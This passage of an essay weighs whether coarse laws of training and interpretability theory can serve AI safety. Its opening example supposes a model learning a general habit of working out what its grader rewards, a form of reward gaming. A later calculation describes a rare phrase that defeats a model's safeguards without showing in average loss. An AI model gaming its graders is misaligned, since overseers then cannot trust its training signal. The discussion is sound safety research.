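A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds in a single environment. A trick that works only there earns reward in every round, and so does a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick earns reward in only 100 rounds, while the habit still earns it in all 1,000. Developers who vary the training to discourage narrow tricks could therefore encourage the general habit, which is worse. If the hypothesis held, it would be a useful law for safety research because it concerns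 a trait people worry about. Researchers could test it by training copies of a model on few or many environments with the same total computation.

### Can coarse laws see what matters?

*Interpretability through two lenses* develops the hope for laws like those of gases more fully. It argues that features and circuits add to the complexity they are meant to reduce, since researchers have to attach extra networks to a model and then interpret millions of features. Its author would like something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. The reader who objected that such laws could not catch a one-sentence rhyme also proposed a test for them, that a variable is worth having only if somebody can use it to steer the model easily and predictably. This reader expected many failures to be narrow exploits, which would happen without any single quantity first passing a warning level.

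A calculation supports that objection for the loss. Suppose one text in a million contains a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards, and the model's loss on that text is 5 higher than it should be. The average loss rises by 0.000005. OpenAI's loss fell by more than four thousand times that much in an ordinary year, so nobody would notice the exploit in the average.

The essay's author replied that the second law was only an illustration. A general principle can guide people without being precise or practical, as the impossibility of perpetual motion does. The author still found the messy details of features and circuits fascinating. Pretraining loss shows another way a coarse variable can be useful for safety. Kaplan and Pachocki both discuss limits on loss as a way to slow AI development until people can understand and monitor the models. Such a limit would not need to reveal any particular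 exploit, although Kaplan warns that it has drawbacks.

Simon and colleagues concede that laws of training also don't explain what a given model's activations mean. To illustrate the difficulty, they invite readers to write a formula that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, a task so hard that people trained networks to do it. But they argue that a theory can still help interpretability researchers by checking their assumptions, such as that features are directions or that only a few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues did this on a small scale when they calculated how rare a feature must be before a toy network stores it in superposition.

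They also hope that learning mechanics can do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. A biologist can describe a whale's hip bones without evolution but can't explain why a whale has them. Similarly, a circuit that looks pointless in a finished model might make sense as a leftover from an earlier stage of training, like the memorised answers that Nanda and colleagues found in the network that learned addition.

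The sceptical reviewer was not persuaded that this adds up to a theory of deep learning. Learning mechanics does not aim to recover the algorithm inside any particular network, so it could not be used to audit one rigorously, and most of its results so far explain facts that people already knew. In the reviewer's opinion, Simon and colleagues make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. They respond to similar doubts by arguing that large sciences usually take decades to develop, that deep learning became successful only recently, and that partial theories can help before a complete one exists. Learning-rate transfer is their best example of a useful partial theory, because it works on models far too complicated to solve.
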